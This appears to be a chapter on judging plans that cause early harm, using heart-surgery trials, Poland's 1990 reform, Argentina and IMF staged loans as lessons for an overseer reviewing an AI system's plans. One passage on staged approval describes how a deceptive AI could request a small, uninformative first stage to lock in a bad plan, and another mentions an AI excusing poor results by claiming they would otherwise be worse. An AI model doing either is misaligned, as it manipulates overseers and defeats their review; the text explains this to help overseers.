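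The hint is weak because the 14-point gap comes from groups of 54 and 60 patients, so its margin of error is about 18 points. Doctors also chose whom to test, because the researchers had dropped a rule requiring the test for everyone after it slowed enrolment. Katikireddy and Samim (2022), in *Myocardial viability assessment and utility in contemporary management of ischemic cardiomyopathy*, object that both tests can mistake thin living muscle for scar, and argue that magnetic resonance and PET scans would sort patients better. The theory might therefore have failed because the tests were poor.

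Ten years of follow-up still did not support the hibernation theory. Acerbo, Cesaro and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the role of coronary artery revascularization*, report that viability did not predict who benefited from surgery. Patients with viable muscle tended to recover some pumping strength on either treatment, but this recovery did not lead to longer survival. Acerbo and colleagues think it more likely that bypasses protect the remaining muscle from future heart attacks and fatal heart rhythm disturbances. The causes of death fit that explanation, with 74 sudden cardiac deaths with surgery and 99 without, as cited by Lacalle, Bazal and colleagues (2026) in *Role of Coronary Revascularization in Patients with Ischemic Heart Disease*. But cardiologists came to favour this explanation after seeing the results, so it has not yet passed the kind of test that the hibernation theory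 failed.

An overseer who demanded a sound justification before approving surgery might have rejected a plan that worked, or restricted it to the wrong patients.

### The same justification for stents

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open. A cardiologist inserts it through a blood vessel, without opening the chest, so stents might improve blood flow without the early deaths from surgery. The British trial REVIVED-BCIS2 tested this in 700 patients. All of them had viable muscle in the areas that the stents would supply, so according to the hibernation theory they were the patients who should benefit.

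Stents did not reduce deaths. Marquis-Gravel and colleagues had complete data for 666 of the patients and counted 105 deaths in each group, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.76 to 1.31). Acerbo and colleagues note that patients with stents reported a better quality of life at 6 and 12 months, but that the advantage had faded by two years. An overseer who judged the plan on its first year would have seen an improvement and no sign of harm.

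Lacalle and colleagues conclude that stents probably have no effect on survival. The result supports this, but the interval also includes 0.84, the hazard ratio for surgery at ten years. The median follow-up was only 41 months, and in STICH even five years was too short to show the benefit of surgery. But stents carry little of the early risk that delayed that benefit, so any gain from them should have had less early harm to offset.

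The two trials also enrolled different patients. The figures below combine both treatment groups in each trial and use data from *Medical therapy and outcomes in REVIVED-BCIS2 and STICHES* (Ryan, Petrie and colleagues, 2025).

| | STICH | REVIVED-BCIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of enrolment | 2002–2007 | 2013–2020 |
| Average age | 60 | 69 |
| Previous heart attack | 77% | 53% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 8% | 18% |
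| No chest pain from the heart | 36% | 66% |
| Implanted defibrillator | 2% | 21% |

Doctors probably sent patients who seemed well suited to bypass surgery straight to a surgeon, so few of those patients would have entered the stent trial. We therefore can't safely conclude that bypasses work and stents do not. The trials do show that the same justification, reviving heart muscle, could be given for a plan that saved lives and for one that apparently did not.

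Treatment had also improved between the trials. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Ryan and colleagues found that people on drugs alone in REVIVED-BCIS2 did better than people who had surgery in STICH. In matched groups, the rate of death or hospital admission for heart failure was 38 percent lower among those on drugs alone. The comparison was not randomized, so unmeasured differences between the patients may explain some of the gap. But by the time STICH had shown that surgery was worth its early deaths, the drugs it was compared with were out of date. Researchers do not know whether surgery adds as much to today's drugs, and another ten-year trial would have the same problem.

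### Raising the dose in steps, and the CAST trial

Beta-blockers, a standard drug treatment for heart failure, can also make patients worse at first. They block the effect of adrenaline, which a failing heart depends on to keep up its output, so a full dose at the start can leave a patient breathless and swollen with fluid. For years doctors avoided these drugs in heart failure. But over several months the heart often grows stronger, and in large trials around 2000, beta-blockers cut deaths by about a third.

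Doctors manage the early harm from beta-blockers by raising the dose in stages. They typically start carvedilol at 3.125 mg twice a day and double the dose no more than once every two weeks, up to 25 mg. If fluid builds up, they can give more of a drug that removes it, or return to the previous dose. A surgeon can't introduce a bypass gradually, because a partly finished one doesn't help the patient. In the STICH trial, the monitoring committee could have stopped further operations, but it could not undo those already done.

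Giving the treatment in steps limits the harm, but a patient who tolerates each dose has shown only that the treatment is bearable. Doctors believe it prolongs life because earlier trials compared thousands of patients with and without it.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, shows that relying on an early measurement instead can lead doctors to prescribe drugs that raise the risk of death. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress those beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The CAST researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, kept only those whose extra beats decreased, and assigned them at random to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743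 on placebo.

Every patient in that comparison had passed the early check. The extra beats were a surrogate for the risk of death, and the drugs reduced them while making death more likely. An overseer who reviewed the treatment in stages and checked only the extra beats would have approved it every time.

### What a comparison group adds

Doctors could not have discovered the harm in CAST by watching their own patients, because some people die after a heart attack whatever treatment they receive. A doctor who lost a patient on flecainide could reasonably blame the disease. The trial's placebo group showed how many deaths to expect without the drug.

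Random assignment also matters. *Percutaneous coronary intervention outcomes in patients with stable coronary disease* (DeVore, Yow and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier pooled data, mostly from non-randomised patients, in which stents seemed to cut deaths by 27 percent. In the researchers' own hospital records, patients who received stents had stronger hearts to begin with and were more likely to be taking the right drugs. After the researchers matched patients on 24 characteristics, the apparent reduction was 13 percent, which could have been due to chance. REVIVED-BCIS2, which randomised patients, found no reduction. These studies covered different patients, but one would expect this pattern if doctors had tended to give stents to people who were going to do better anyway.

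Even a randomised trial shows only a treatment's average effect. In STICH, surgery prevented about one death for every 14 patients over ten years, but nobody can tell which patients it saved. A patient who died a week after the operation might have lived for years without it, and one who lived another 12 years might have done so on drugs alone.

An overseer judging a single plan, like a doctor treating a single patient, has no comparison group. If an AI system wanted to merge clinics in a hundred similar regions, the overseer could allow the mergers in fifty chosen at random, leave the rest alone and compare the two groups a year later. With only one region, the overseer can watch the number of treated patients fall and perhaps recover, but has to estimate what would have happened if the clinics had stayed open.

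## Poland's 1990 reform and the forecasts it missed

A government that reforms a whole economy has no comparison group either, since it cannot also run the same country without the reform. In autumn 1989, Poland's first government led by non-communists in more than forty years faced empty shops and prices that rose by about 55 percent in October alone. On 1 January 1990, its finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, began rapid reforms that soon became known as shock therapy. The early harm was several times worse than the government had forecast. Ten years later, the economy was more than a quarter larger than before the reform.

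Berg and Blanchard (1994) describe the main parts of the reform in *Stabilization and Transition*. The government freed most of the prices it still controlled and sharply raised the rest, especially for energy. These increases could easily have pushed up wages and then prices again, so the government also cut subsidies to balance the budget, made banks pay 36 percent a month for central bank credit in January, and taxed firms that raised wages beyond a limit. It fixed a low exchange rate for the zloty and removed most limits on trade. Privatising the large state firms had to wait, and by the end of 1991 the government had sold only 26 of them.

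The argument for accepting early harm was the J-curve. Output and employment would fall first, because subsidised firms had to shrink or close before their workers and machines could be put to better use, and the gains would come once new firms had grown. Hellman recounts in *Winners Take All* (1998) that the political scientist Adam Przeworski compared reform to crossing a "valley of transition" to reach higher hills. Przeworski expected voters to turn against reform while still in the valley, so governments would advance, retreat and start again.

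The Polish government expected the initial downturn to be mild. Kolodko (1991) reports in *Inflation Stabilization in Poland* that it aimed for inflation of 1 percent a month by the middle of 1990 and a return to growth after half a year, and that the International Monetary Fund approved the programme. Kolodko and Rutkowski (1991) compare the year's forecasts with the first results in *The Problem of Transition from a Socialist to a Free Market Economy*.

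| Measure | Forecast for 1990 | First result |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −5% | −25% |
| Gross national product | −3% | −18% |
| Unemployment rate | 2% | 6.3% |
| Consumer prices | +60% | +580% |
| Real earnings | −20% | −30% |
| Trade balance | −$0.8 billion | +$2.2 billion |

In November the prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, ran for president and won 18 percent of the vote.

### How large the misses were

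Some of these misses were smaller than they looked. Kolodko's monthly figures compound to a price rise of about 230 percent between December 1989 and November 1990. The figure of 580 percent probably compares average prices in 1990 with average prices in 1989, so it includes inflation from before the programme began. The government also expected prices to rise by 45 percent in January and 20 percent in February, which compounds to 74 percent, more than the 60 percent the table gives as the forecast for the whole year. The 60 percent and 580 percent figures may therefore not measure the same thing. An overseer who plans to check a forecast should settle beforehand what both sides will count.

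Estimates of the fall in output also shrank as the statistics improved. Berg and Blanchard give an official figure of 12 percent for the fall in gross domestic product (GDP) and cite another estimate, by Berg and Jeffrey Sachs, of about 5 percent. Sachs had advised the Polish government and had a stake in the lower number, but there was good reason to suspect that the official figure undercounted output, because official statistics in former communist countries tended to miss new private businesses. The fall was about four times the forecast on the official figure and less than twice the forecast on the lower estimate. An overseer deciding at the end of 1990 would not have had either figure.

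GDP fell by another 7 percent in 1991 and then began to grow. According to Kolodko's *A Two-thirds Rate of Success* (2009), it passed its 1989 level in 1996 and was 27 percent above it in 2000. The time spent below the starting level also matters, as it does with heart surgery. The shortfalls from 1990 to 1995 add up to about 70 percent of one year's output at the 1989 level, and later gains did not make up for them until 2000. This sum probably overstates the harm the programme did, because the economy was already shrinking in 1989 and output might have fallen below that year's level even without reform.

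### What a strict check would have ordered

An overseer who stopped every plan whose intermediate predictions failed would have stopped Poland's reform in December 1990. All six forecasts in the table were wrong, four of them by a factor of three or more. The trade balance was better than expected, but this was partly because the recession had reduced imports.

In mid-1990, the same overseer would have preferred Yugoslavia's programme, which was similar to Poland's and carried out at the same time. Yugoslav inflation fell from 64 percent a month in December 1989 to zero in the second quarter of 1990, while Polish inflation was still well above target. But Yugoslavia's success lasted only a few months, and prices were climbing again by the end of the year. The country broke apart in war in 1991, though the war had causes far beyond economic policy and does not prove that the programme was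 bad.

The result of a check can also depend on which version of a forecast the overseer uses, since a plan can appear to be on course simply because its forecasts keep moving towards the results. Kolodko lists the inflation projected for each month of 1990. The projection for January was 45 percent, against an actual 79 percent, but February's was 23 percent against 24, and March's was 6 percent against 5. January alone accounted for about four fifths of the gap between projected and actual inflation that had opened by November. However, the programme's original target for the middle of the year was 1 percent a month, and the projection for June was 3 percent, so somebody had evidently revised it. Actual inflation in June was 3.4 percent, close to the revised projection but more than three times the original target.

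The missed output forecast was weak evidence against the programme. *The Transition Economies After Ten Years* (Fischer and Sahay, 2000) reports that output fell in all 25 of the former communist economies it studied, and by far more than economists had expected. This happened both in countries that recovered and in countries that did not, so a missed forecast was about as likely in either case. The depth of the fall was more informative. It averaged 28 percent in Central and Eastern Europe, where recovery came sooner, and 54 percent in the former Soviet republics outside the Baltics. But Poland went first, so in 1990 nobody could know that its fall would be relatively mild.

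Most of the harm was also over by December 1990. Kolodko dates the bulk of the recession to January and February, and Berg and Blanchard's figures for industrial sales are roughly level from the spring onwards. The lost output was a reason to abandon the programme only if doing so would bring it back, and there is little sign that it would have. The government relaxed its policy in the second half of the year, spending more and lowering interest rates, and overall activity stayed flat.

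The missed forecasts were more useful for finding errors in the government's model. The government had expected state firms to respond to competition by becoming more efficient and producing more. Instead, Kolodko and Rutkowski observe, they raised prices and cut output. Berg and Blanchard collected surveys of firms that point to a collapse in demand. In October 1989, 62 percent of firms said that shortages of supplies or workers limited their production, and by April 1990 only 10 percent did. The government's model was therefore wrong, but the error did not ruin the plan. An overseer who finds a false assumption still has to ask how much of the remaining plan depends on it.

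### Whether a milder programme would have done better

Kolodko and Rutkowski called shock therapy "the only justifiable course" given Poland's inflation, and they did not want to go back to the old system. They blamed the way the government had carried it out. In their view, it had held wages down too much, made credit too expensive in the first two months, and devalued the zloty so far that imports fell, which reduced production. They thought milder measures would have achieved the same reforms with less harm.

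Their argument about wages conflicts with their own evidence. From February to April, the limit let a firm's wage bill rise by only a fifth of the rate of inflation, and they blame this for the collapse in household spending. But they also report that wages in early 1990 were well below the limit. Kolodko's tables imply that firms could have paid about 19 percent more in January without incurring the tax, so a looser limit would probably have made little difference in those months. Kolodko has a better case that the government should not have let firms save up their unused allowance, because firms later used it for large wage rises that fed inflation. The objections to the interest rate and the exchange rate do not depend on the wage limit.

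In 2009 Kolodko estimated that with better policies Poland's GDP in 2007 would have been 161 percent above its 1989 level, rather than 66 percent. But his alternative path begins with a fall of 3.1 percent in 1990, which is the government's own failed forecast. He defends this by arguing that when results fall short of well-founded forecasts, the policy was at fault, not the forecasts. By that reasoning, no well-founded forecast could ever be too optimistic. Kolodko was finance minister in the mid-1990s, and he credits the programme of those years with much of Poland's growth.

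He is more persuasive on what people could have known at the time. He recalls that critics warned before the programme started that industrial production would fall by 25 percent in the first year, and that government advisers ridiculed them. If so, an overseer could have compared two forecasts instead of checking only one, and the critics' forecast was much more accurate. But that forecast was only about the programme Poland chose, so it would not have shown that the critics' own plans would work.

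Nobody can observe how Poland would have fared under a milder programme, or none. The effects of the programme it chose are also hard to separate from those of another shock, the collapse of the system of trade among communist countries at the beginning of 1991. Berg and Blanchard report that prices of imports from Poland's former partners rose by 161 percent in a year, compared with 23 percent for its exports to them, and that the volume of trade fell by about 40 percent in each direction. Under a milder programme, Poland would have faced the same shock, perhaps with stronger firms, or perhaps with inflation still out of control.

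The opposite reading, that the plan worked although its model was poor, also depends on how Poland would have done under another plan, which nobody observed. Growth returned in 1992, two years before the policies that Kolodko credits, which supports this reading. But Poland also had rich neighbours to the west and a head start from market reforms in the 1980s, and it might have recovered under several other programmes.

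### Fast and slow reformers

Other countries provide a rough substitute for the missing comparison. Hellman used a World Bank index of how far each former communist country had freed prices, foreign trade and the entry of private firms. If deeper reform caused a larger early fall in output, the countries that had reformed most should have lost the most output in the first years.

| Group | Average output in 1994, as a share of 1989 |
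|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 83% |
| High intermediate reformers | 65% |
| Low intermediate reformers | 57% |
| Slow reformers | 72% |

The countries that stopped partway did worst. Hellman attributes this to the large profits that partial reform creates for a few people, who then have a reason to block the rest. If a government frees foreign trade but keeps domestic oil cheap, for example, the manager of a state firm can buy oil at the low price and sell it abroad at the world price. Freeing the domestic price would end that profit. Bankers, local officials and new owners of privatised firms had welcomed the first reforms but had similar reasons to block the next ones.

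The people who lost from reform obstructed it less than Przeworski's argument suggests. Voters removed reform governments in six of the eleven countries in the two most reformed groups, yet Hellman found only two declines in reform scores in the region between 1989 and 1994, both small. Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997 and continued its reforms. Inequality also fits Hellman's account. On a standard measure, it rose by 18 percent among advanced reformers and by 43 and 53 percent in the two intermediate groups.

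Hellman says that such comparisons cannot establish causes. His figures also date from 1994, when many of the slower reformers had not yet reached their lowest point. But if he is right, stopping a staged commitment after the second of four steps may leave people worse off than either finishing or never starting. Those who profit from the second step may also be the ones advising the overseer to stop there.

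Economists still disagree about how fast to reform. Fischer and Sahay, who both worked at the IMF, conclude that faster reform brought quicker recovery and higher growth. Wyplosz (2000), in *Ten Years of Transformation*, also finds that countries that moved early did better, though he says no government could do everything at once. He recalls that some economists had expected output to follow a J-curve and others an L, in which it falls and stays down. Average output in the 15 countries he studied followed a path closer to a U, falling by a cumulative 29 percent and not growing until 1994.

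These comparisons are hard to interpret because nobody assigned countries to fast or slow reform at random. Fischer and Sahay themselves report that the most consistent reformers were mostly also the countries closest to Western Europe, with the fewest years under communist rule. Those countries might have recovered sooner at any speed of reform, just as patients with stronger hearts did better with or without a stent.

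Popov argues in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered* that this is largely what happened. Across 28 countries, including China and Vietnam, he could account for 83 percent of the variation in output changes between 1989 and 1996 with three measures: how distorted the economy had been under central planning, how high inflation was, and how strong the rule of law was relative to democracy. Adding the extent of liberalisation did not improve the fit. Vietnam freed most of its prices at once in 1989 and China freed its prices slowly, but both kept growing. Uzbekistan reformed little and lost 18 percent of its output between 1990 and 1995, while the Baltic states reformed quickly and lost between 36 and 60 percent in the early 1990s.

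Popov's regression may understate the benefit of reform. Inflation is partly a result of policy, so if fast reformers did better because they brought inflation down sooner, a comparison that holds inflation constant hides that advantage. Popov also accepts that liberalisation helped growth once recovery had begun. His evidence is strongest against the claim that speed was the main cause of the early losses. It also matters to an overseer choosing a base rate, because the overall success rate of radical reforms averages over Poland, Vietnam and Russia, whose starting points had little in common.

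### Argentina since December 2023

Javier Milei became president of Argentina in December 2023, at the end of a year in which prices rose 211 percent. In his inaugural speech he announced a shock programme and predicted that output, jobs and real wages would fall and poverty would rise before people saw the benefits. He also said inflation would persist for a time because money affects prices with a lag of 18 to 24 months.

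The harm Milei had forecast came when he said it would. Argentina's official poverty rate rose from about 42 percent in the second half of 2023 to 53 percent in the first half of 2024. Milei had been more candid than the Polish government, but the accuracy of his forecast was little evidence for his plan, because his opponents expected the same harm.

Several of the promised benefits followed. The government ran a budget surplus in 2024, and monthly inflation fell from 25.5 percent in December 2023 to under 3 percent a year later. By the first half of 2025, the poverty rate was about 32 percent, lower than before Milei took office. On that measure, Argentina had completed a J-curve in about 18 months. Critics say the official price index, which relies on household spending patterns from 2004 and 2005, gives too little weight to utilities, whose prices rose especially fast, and so may make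 the fall in poverty look larger than it was.

Inflation has since stopped falling. Prices rose 2.2 percent in October 2026, above the 1.9 percent analysts had forecast, and the annual rate was 33.1 percent (Lopez, 2026, *Argentina October Inflation Rises to 2.2%*). A year earlier, the annual rate was about 31 percent. The lag of 18 to 24 months ended in December 2025 at the latest, so it no longer explains why prices are still rising this fast.

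Pedrazzoli (2026), in *La inflación no baja*, calls zero inflation a pillar of Milei's programme and notes that October's increase was the highest in six months. She blames the government's own increases in utility charges, since the category that includes household utilities and fuels rose by 4.2 percent. Supporters can point to core inflation, which excludes regulated and seasonal prices and was at its lowest since July 2025, according to EconoTimes in *Argentina Inflation Tops Forecast as Core Rate Hits 15-Month Low* (2026). The dispute is about another case of early harm. If the higher charges are a one-time correction that lets the state stop paying subsidies, overall inflation should fall towards the core rate once the increases end, and that explanation was wrong if it doesn't.

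The evidence on output is mixed too. GDP fell by 0.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026 as consumption and investment declined, but in the first half of the year it was 2.2 percent higher than a year before (iProfesional, *El PBI cayó 0,6% en el segundo trimestre*, 2026). Mining, farming and fishing led the growth in those months (Manzoni, *En junio, la economía creció 0,8% mensual y 2,7% interanual*, 2026). Mining and fishing employ few people, which may help explain why national output can grow while many households see no improvement. Unemployment rose to 7.9 percent in the middle of the year (La Prensa, *El PBI cayó 0,6% en el segundo trimestre*, 2026), from 5.7 percent at the end of 2023.

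EconoTimes reports that investors are demanding a higher return on Argentine bonds because they worry that Milei may lose the 2027 election. In the countries Hellman studied, reforms usually outlasted the governments that started them, but investors are evidently not relying on that in Argentina.

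## IMF adjustment loans, paid out in stages

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which approved Poland's programme and has lent heavily to Argentina, lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency, on condition that they change their policies. It usually pays most of the money in instalments, and few institutions have practised this kind of staged commitment for so long. Before each instalment it reviews the country's progress, and it can refuse to pay.

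Many of these loans finance structural adjustment. Easterly (2004), in *What did structural adjustment adjust*, traces the idea to February 1980, when the World Bank's board approved a new kind of loan in return for reforms to a country's trade and prices. The Bank's president, Robert McNamara, expected to support each borrower for three to five years. The IMF also expanded this kind of lending in the 1980s. A typical programme cuts the budget deficit, devalues the currency, lets markets set prices and opens the country to trade. Spending cuts and more expensive imports often hurt people first, and growth is supposed to follow.

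The IMF describes the process in its guide to conditionality, its word for attaching conditions to loans. The government sets out its plan in a letter of intent. It may have to take some steps, called prior actions, before the IMF approves any money. It then has to meet numerical limits, called quantitative performance criteria, such as a ceiling on borrowing from the central bank. It also promises slower reforms, such as reorganising state firms, which the IMF weighs as part of the programme's overall performance. If the government misses a performance criterion, the IMF's executive board can waive it when it believes the programme will still succeed, for example because the breach was small or temporary. Without a waiver, the IMF withholds the instalment, and the programme stays suspended until the two sides agree on corrections or give up.

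Ghana received a waiver in July 2026. Its central bank had slightly exceeded the limit on its claims on the government and public bodies because of a domestic gold-buying scheme. The IMF's board accepted that the breach was temporary and that Ghana had corrected it, and released the last $371 million of a $3 billion loan, according to Xinhua's *IMF board approves final 371-mln-USD disbursement for Ghana after economic reform review* (2026). This was an easy case because Ghana's economy had grown by 6 percent in 2025.

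The performance criteria always concern things the government controls. This is fair to the borrower, which should not lose its loan because of a drought. But as a result, a review mainly checks whether the government has carried out the plan, and a government can faithfully carry out a bad plan. The board also discusses growth, but a shortfall in growth does not by itself stop a payment.

### What the first stage is worth

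The value of paying in stages depends on how much the first stage reveals. Suppose a plan has two stages that cost 10 each. If the plan is farsighted, which has a probability of 0.6, completing it gains 50. If it is a malfunction, completing it loses a further 40. An overseer who approves both stages at once can expect

−20 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = −6

and should refuse. Now suppose the overseer approves only the first stage, which exposes a faulty plan with probability q. Dropping a faulty plan at that point saves the 10 for the second stage and the further loss of 40. Since the plan is faulty in 40 percent of cases, this adds 0.4 × q × 50, or 20q, and the plan is worth

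−6 + 20q

Staging therefore makes the plan worth starting only if q exceeds 0.3. If the first stage always exposed a faulty plan, the value would be 14. If early harm looks the same whether the plan is farsighted or a malfunction, q is close to zero and the overseer can expect to lose 6, the same as with no review between stages.

An overseer who reacts to uninformative harm does even worse. The 10 lost in the first stage can't be recovered, and completing the plan from there is worth −10 + 30 − 16, or 4, so an overseer who has learned nothing should continue. One who stops half the time because the harm looks bad loses 8 on average, including the first-stage loss.

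A deceptive system can exploit the same arithmetic. The plan is not worth starting, at −6, but once the first stage is done, it is worth finishing, at 4. The system can ask for approval of the first stage alone, describe it as a small trial, and design it to reveal as little as possible. Before approving a trial, the overseer should ask what result would stop the plan and how likely a faulty plan is to produce that result.

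Real reviews also stop some good plans. The check described earlier, which catches 80 percent of malfunctions but also rejects 20 percent of farsighted plans, would raise the value of this plan from −6 to 5.2. Stopping malfunctions adds 16, and stopping farsighted plans subtracts 4.8.

### The cost of turning back

So far we have assumed that the overseer loses nothing by dropping the plan. If dropping it causes a loss of r, perhaps because the government has to rehire the officials it dismissed, the value becomes −6 + q(20 − 0.4r).

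| Cost of dropping the plan | Value in stages | Plan is worth starting if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 + 20q | q is above 0.3 |
| 20 | −6 + 12q | q is above 0.5 |
| 35 | −6 + 6q | never, since even a perfect review only breaks even |

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) presents a fuller model, based on Eastern Europe after communism. In it, nobody knows beforehand whether the reforms will benefit the country or who will gain. The government can introduce everything at once, in a "big bang", or start with one reform and let people learn from it what the others are likely to do. Gradual reform is easier to begin because voters risk less when they can still turn back after the first step. The model also implies that a government should start with reforms whose winners will support the next ones. The wrong order can create opponents of further reform,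 as with Hellman's oil traders, who gained from the first reforms and then blocked the rest.

The model also covers private investment. Under a big bang, firms may wait to see whether the reforms last before investing. Gradual reform can give them less reason to wait, and in the 1993 version of the paper Dewatripont and Roland conclude that the resulting investment may make the reforms harder to reverse. A government that is sure of its reforms will welcome this, but an overseer who is still unsure should worry, because each step that wins supporters and investment also makes the plan harder to reverse. In the example, with q at 0.4, the plan is worth 2 when it can be dropped without loss and −1.2 when dropping it brings a loss of 20.

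Waiting can also do harm. If prices are rising by 50 percent a month, much of the economy may be ruined by the time a government has spent a year learning from its first reform.

### Countries that borrow are already in trouble

Countries under IMF programmes often grow slowly, but that is weak evidence of the programmes' effect. As Easterly remarks, hospital patients are sicker than people in the street, and nobody concludes that hospitals make them ill. Researchers have to estimate how the same country would have grown without the programme, and countries that never asked for help are a poor comparison because they differ from those that did.

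A researcher can adjust for differences that appear in the statistics, such as low reserves of foreign currency, but unrecorded differences are harder to adjust for. A determined government, for example, may be more likely both to seek a loan and to revive its economy. The researcher would then attribute to the loan some of the recovery that the government's determination caused.

Przeworski and James Vreeland (2000), in *The Effect of IMF Programs on Economic Growth*, tried to correct for both kinds. They first estimated how likely each country was to be under a programme in each year. This took two equations, because a programme needs the consent of both the government and the IMF, and a researcher who sees no programme can't tell which of them refused. They then estimated growth with and without a programme, adding a term for unrecorded factors that seemed to influence both participation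 and growth. Countries grew about one and a half percentage points a year more slowly under a programme. After leaving, they grew faster than if they had stayed, but no faster than if they had never taken part. On these estimates, the programmes themselves caused the early harm, and no later gain made up for it.

Other researchers used different corrections and reached different answers. Easterly cites a 1992 World Bank study that found adjustment lending raised growth by four percentage points in middle-income countries and two in poor ones. Hutchison, in *Selection Bias and the Output Costs of IMF Programs*, attributes the apparent harm mainly to the dire state countries are in when they sign up. Bas and Stone (2014), in *Adverse selection and growth under IMF programs*, object that Przeworski and Vreeland treated the government's decision and the IMF's as separate, although a government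 considers how the IMF will respond when it applies. They attribute the apparent harm to adverse selection, meaning that the countries keenest to borrow tend to have the worst prospects.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of the fund's management, reviewed programmes between 2008 and 2019 in *Findings, Lessons, and Recommendations* (2021). The evaluators estimated significant growth benefits compared with having no programme, and found that the reforms raised growth after programmes ended. Przeworski and Vreeland found nearly the opposite, but they studied a different period and many of the programmes were different, so the two results could both be right.

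Researchers still disagree about how IMF adjustment loans affect growth. Sadeh, Bitton and Reinsberg describe the record as mixed and list studies on both sides. Rinner, Gallagher and Ray (2026), in *Adjustment without Accumulation*, are less favourable, writing that research shows limited economic success, with some exceptions. Their own study examines investment, which earlier researchers had neglected.

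Estimates of the programmes' effect on annual growth run from a loss of one and a half percentage points to a gain of four. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about how the borrowing countries would have done without the loans, which nobody could observe. An overseer looking for a base rate for adjustment programmes could therefore find a credible estimate to support almost any decision.

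### Nineteen loans each

Easterly studied what happened to countries that borrowed repeatedly. The 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans from the IMF and World Bank between 1980 and 1999 averaged 19 each. Argentina received 30, and Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire received 26 each. Income per person in the 20 countries grew by an average of 0.1 percent a year, compared with 0.3 percent in all developing countries. In 1983 the World Bank had projected growth of 3.3 percent a year for developing countries, and none of the 20 reached that rate.

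A country may receive a second loan because the first one failed or because adjustment takes several loans. Easterly pointed out that if several are needed, countries should improve as they receive more of them, or at least after some minimum number. He found that about half of countries had severe distortions, such as inflation above 40 percent or a badly overvalued currency, however many loans they had received. Distortions became rarer over the two decades, but after he accounted for that trend, additional loans made no clear difference.

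This evidence is weaker than it looks because a country that recovers after three loans stops borrowing, so the countries still borrowing after 15 are the ones that did not recover. The share of borrowers with distortions could stay flat even if each successive loan corrected the distortions in a few countries. Easterly also found no positive effect on policies or growth when he used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how much a country borrows but do not otherwise affect its results. Such factors are hard to find. A country's political ties, for example, affect its trade as well as its loans.

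He is most convincing when he works out what a defender of the loans has to believe. Mexico received 20 loans, and its income per person grew by 0.4 percent a year. If the World Bank was right that lending added four percentage points to annual growth, income per person would have fallen by 3.6 percent a year without the loans, or more than 40 percent over 15 years. Such a collapse is possible but would be extraordinary, and a defender should be able to say what would have caused it. When an AI system excuses a poor result by saying that things would otherwise have been worse, an overseer can likewise ask how much worse, and why.

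### Forecasts that are usually too high

The evaluators who found benefits from IMF programmes also found that growth consistently fell short of the IMF's forecasts. The average shortfall was at least half a percentage point a year in about half the programmes, and more than one and a half points in a quarter of them. A shortfall of one and a half points a year for three years leaves an economy more than 4 percent smaller than its government planned for, with less tax revenue to repay its debts.

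The later years were no better. *Growth and Adjustment Outcomes of IMF-Supported Programs*, a companion chapter from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reports that the median shortfall for standard loans averaged 1.1 points in the third to fifth years after a programme began. In the median programme for a poor country, the IMF forecast a steady recovery over three years, but growth picked up a little at the start and then declined. An overseer who judged such a programme by its first year would have been too hopeful.

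The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Program Design and Outcomes*, which covers 2002 to 2023, found that very large loans had worse results relative to forecasts than ordinary ones, though the countries that received them generally started in worse condition.

The error came partly from economic models and partly from negotiation. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found in its case studies that political considerations encouraged both sides to agree to ambitious growth figures. A high forecast makes a country's debt look affordable and its spending cuts bearable, which helps the government sell the plan at home and helps the IMF justify the loan. A missed forecast is therefore weak evidence against a programme, as it was in Poland. Except in crises, most of the programmes the evaluators studied kept output roughly in line with a benchmark that allowed for external events, so the forecasts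 were often more flawed than the programmes.

### Greece from 2010

In May 2010 the euro-area governments and the IMF promised Greece €110 billion, €30 billion of it from the IMF. Greece had to cut its budget deficit sharply. Because it used the euro, it could not devalue its currency to help its exporters. The table compares the programme's original growth forecasts with the results recorded by 2013. Later revisions made the recession look deeper.

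| Year | Forecast growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −4.0% | −4.9% |
| 2011 | −2.6% | −7.1% |
| 2012 | +1.1% | −6.4% |

Greece's output fell by 17 percent over the three years, compared with a forecast fall of 5.5 percent. Unemployment reached 25 percent in 2012, ten percentage points above the forecast. In 2019 output was still about a fifth below its 2009 level, so Greece had not completed a J-curve a decade after the crisis began.

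Greece's growth in 2010 was within one percentage point of the forecast, so there was little sign in the first year that the programme would fail. Poland's first-year forecasts were badly wrong, but its reform succeeded. An overseer who continued only the plans with accurate early forecasts would have made the wrong choice in both countries. The IMF completed five reviews of the Greek programme by December 2011 and paid out about two thirds of its share of the funding, before replacing the programme with a new one in March 2012.

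In June 2013 the IMF published a self-assessment, *Ex Post Evaluation of Exceptional Access under the 2010 Stand-By Arrangement*. IMF staff counted it a success that Greece had cut its deficit a great deal and stayed in the euro, and that the rest of the euro area had gained time to build defences. But they conceded that the programme had not restored investors' confidence, that Greek banks had lost 30 percent of their deposits, and that the growth assumptions had been too optimistic. They also thought that reducing Greece's debt at the outset would have been better for Greece, although its European partners would not accept that.

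The self-assessment also describes how the IMF got around its own safeguard. Its rules allowed a loan of this size only if the country's debt was sustainable with high probability, and the staff could not say that about Greece. The board therefore created an exception for cases in which a default might spread to other countries. That danger was real and may have justified the loan, but much of the benefit of avoiding it went to other countries, while Greeks bore most of the burden of the programme.

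In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and Daniel Leigh traced much of the forecasting error to the assumed size of the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which output falls when a government cuts its deficit by one unit. They compared the errors in the IMF's early 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies with the size of the planned cuts. If forecasters had used the right multiplier, the errors would have been unrelated to the cuts. Instead, each additional cut of 1 percent of GDP was associated with output about 1 percent lower than forecast after two years. Forecasters had apparently assumed multipliers of about 0.5, which implies that the true figure was nearer 1.5.

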